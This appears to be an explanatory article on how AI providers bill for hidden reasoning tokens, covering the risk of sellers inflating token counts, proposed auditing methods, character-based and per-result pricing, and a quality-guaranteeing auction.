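A dishonest seller could profit by overcounting reasoning tokens. For the request with 1,500 reasoning tokens on GPT-6.2 Sol, at $10 per million, reporting 10% more would add 0.15 cents to the bill, or $1,500 over a million such requests, and would require no extra computing. The customer would hardly notice, since honest runs of the same question already differ by much more than 10%. Averaging over many requests would not help, because the customer has no independent count for comparison. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) calls this token inflation and describes a similar risk with agents, where customers often cannot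 see how many times the software called a model.

Nobody has shown that a commercial seller does this. The research describes what a dishonest seller could do, and its inflated counts come from experiments. A seller with large business customers would also risk losing them if an employee or a court case revealed the practice.

Sellers can earn more from long reasoning without miscounting anything, for example by setting a high default effort. Sun and colleagues point out that an accurate bill can still include reasoning the customer didn't need. They want sellers to make reasoning charges verifiable and to specify what each effort level controls.

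When OpenAI launched o1 in September 2024, it said it hid the model's reasoning because of user experience, competitive advantage and its wish to monitor that reasoning. A rival could use visible reasoning to train its own model. OpenAI argued that the reasoning is useful for spotting bad behaviour only if the company does not train the model to make it presentable, so it did not want to show users the unpolished text. These reasons for keeping the text from the public don't rule out letting an independent auditor count the tokens.

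### Audits and other ways to charge

Researchers have proposed audits that would not require sellers to publish the reasoning. In *CoIn* (2025), an auditor verifies the count of hidden tokens using coded commitments from the seller. A second check tests whether the reasoning is relevant to the answer, since a seller could otherwise pad the count with useless text. *Predictive Auditing* estimates how much reasoning an answer should have needed and compares that with the bill. Because the same question can take 2.6 times as many tokens on one run as on another, an auditor using this method on a single request can detect only a very large overcount.

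*Token Inflation* (2026) tested three proposed audits and found that a dishonest seller could evade them because the seller controls the evidence. An effective audit would therefore probably need an outsider with access to the seller's machines or records.

Sellers can also charge for something the customer can count, such as characters, as Google used to do for Gemini. But the price then has to cover the hidden reasoning as well. On GPT-6.2 Sol, the 500-token answer has about 2,000 characters and costs 2 cents including its reasoning, so a price of 1 cent per 1,000 characters would bring in the same amount. If the model needed 20,000 reasoning tokens for an answer of the same length, the seller would still collect 2 cents for output that would cost 20.5 cents at the token price. A customer who asked for only the final answer to the lottery question, "116", would pay for three characters,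 however long the model reasoned. The seller would also have a reason to make answers wordier.

Charging by result removes the need to count tokens. By Moon's figures, a seller running Sonnet 5 at its default effort would have to charge at least 7.7 cents per correct maths answer to match its revenue from charging by token. The seller would also gain by using as little reasoning as possible, because it would pay for any excess. But it would need to know how hard the customer's problems are, and little office work is as easy to mark as AIME problems, whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999.

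*Learning the Cost of Reliable Inference* (Rontogiannis, Artola Velasco and Gomez Rodriguez, 2026) proposes an auction that guarantees a minimum average quality instead of paying only for successes. Sellers bid a price per request for a recurring task. The platform scores their answers, excludes sellers whose average quality falls below the customer's minimum, and sends most requests to the lowest remaining bidder. It pays that seller roughly the second-lowest bid. Because a seller's bid affects whether it wins but not what it receives, its best strategy is to bid its true average cost. It gains nothing by reporting more tokens, because the payment does not depend on them.

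If one qualified seller can serve a request for 1 cent and its closest rival for 4 cents, the first seller wins the auction and receives about 4 cents. The customer saves 2 cents if the seller would otherwise have charged a fixed price of 6 cents, but pays 1 cent more if that price would have been 3 cents. In experiments with Llama and Qwen models, Rontogiannis and colleagues found that customers could save when sellers' costs were close together and could pay more when one seller's costs were much lower than the rest. The auction also needs many similar requests and a reliable way to score the answers, so it suits programming with automated tests much better than a chatbot.
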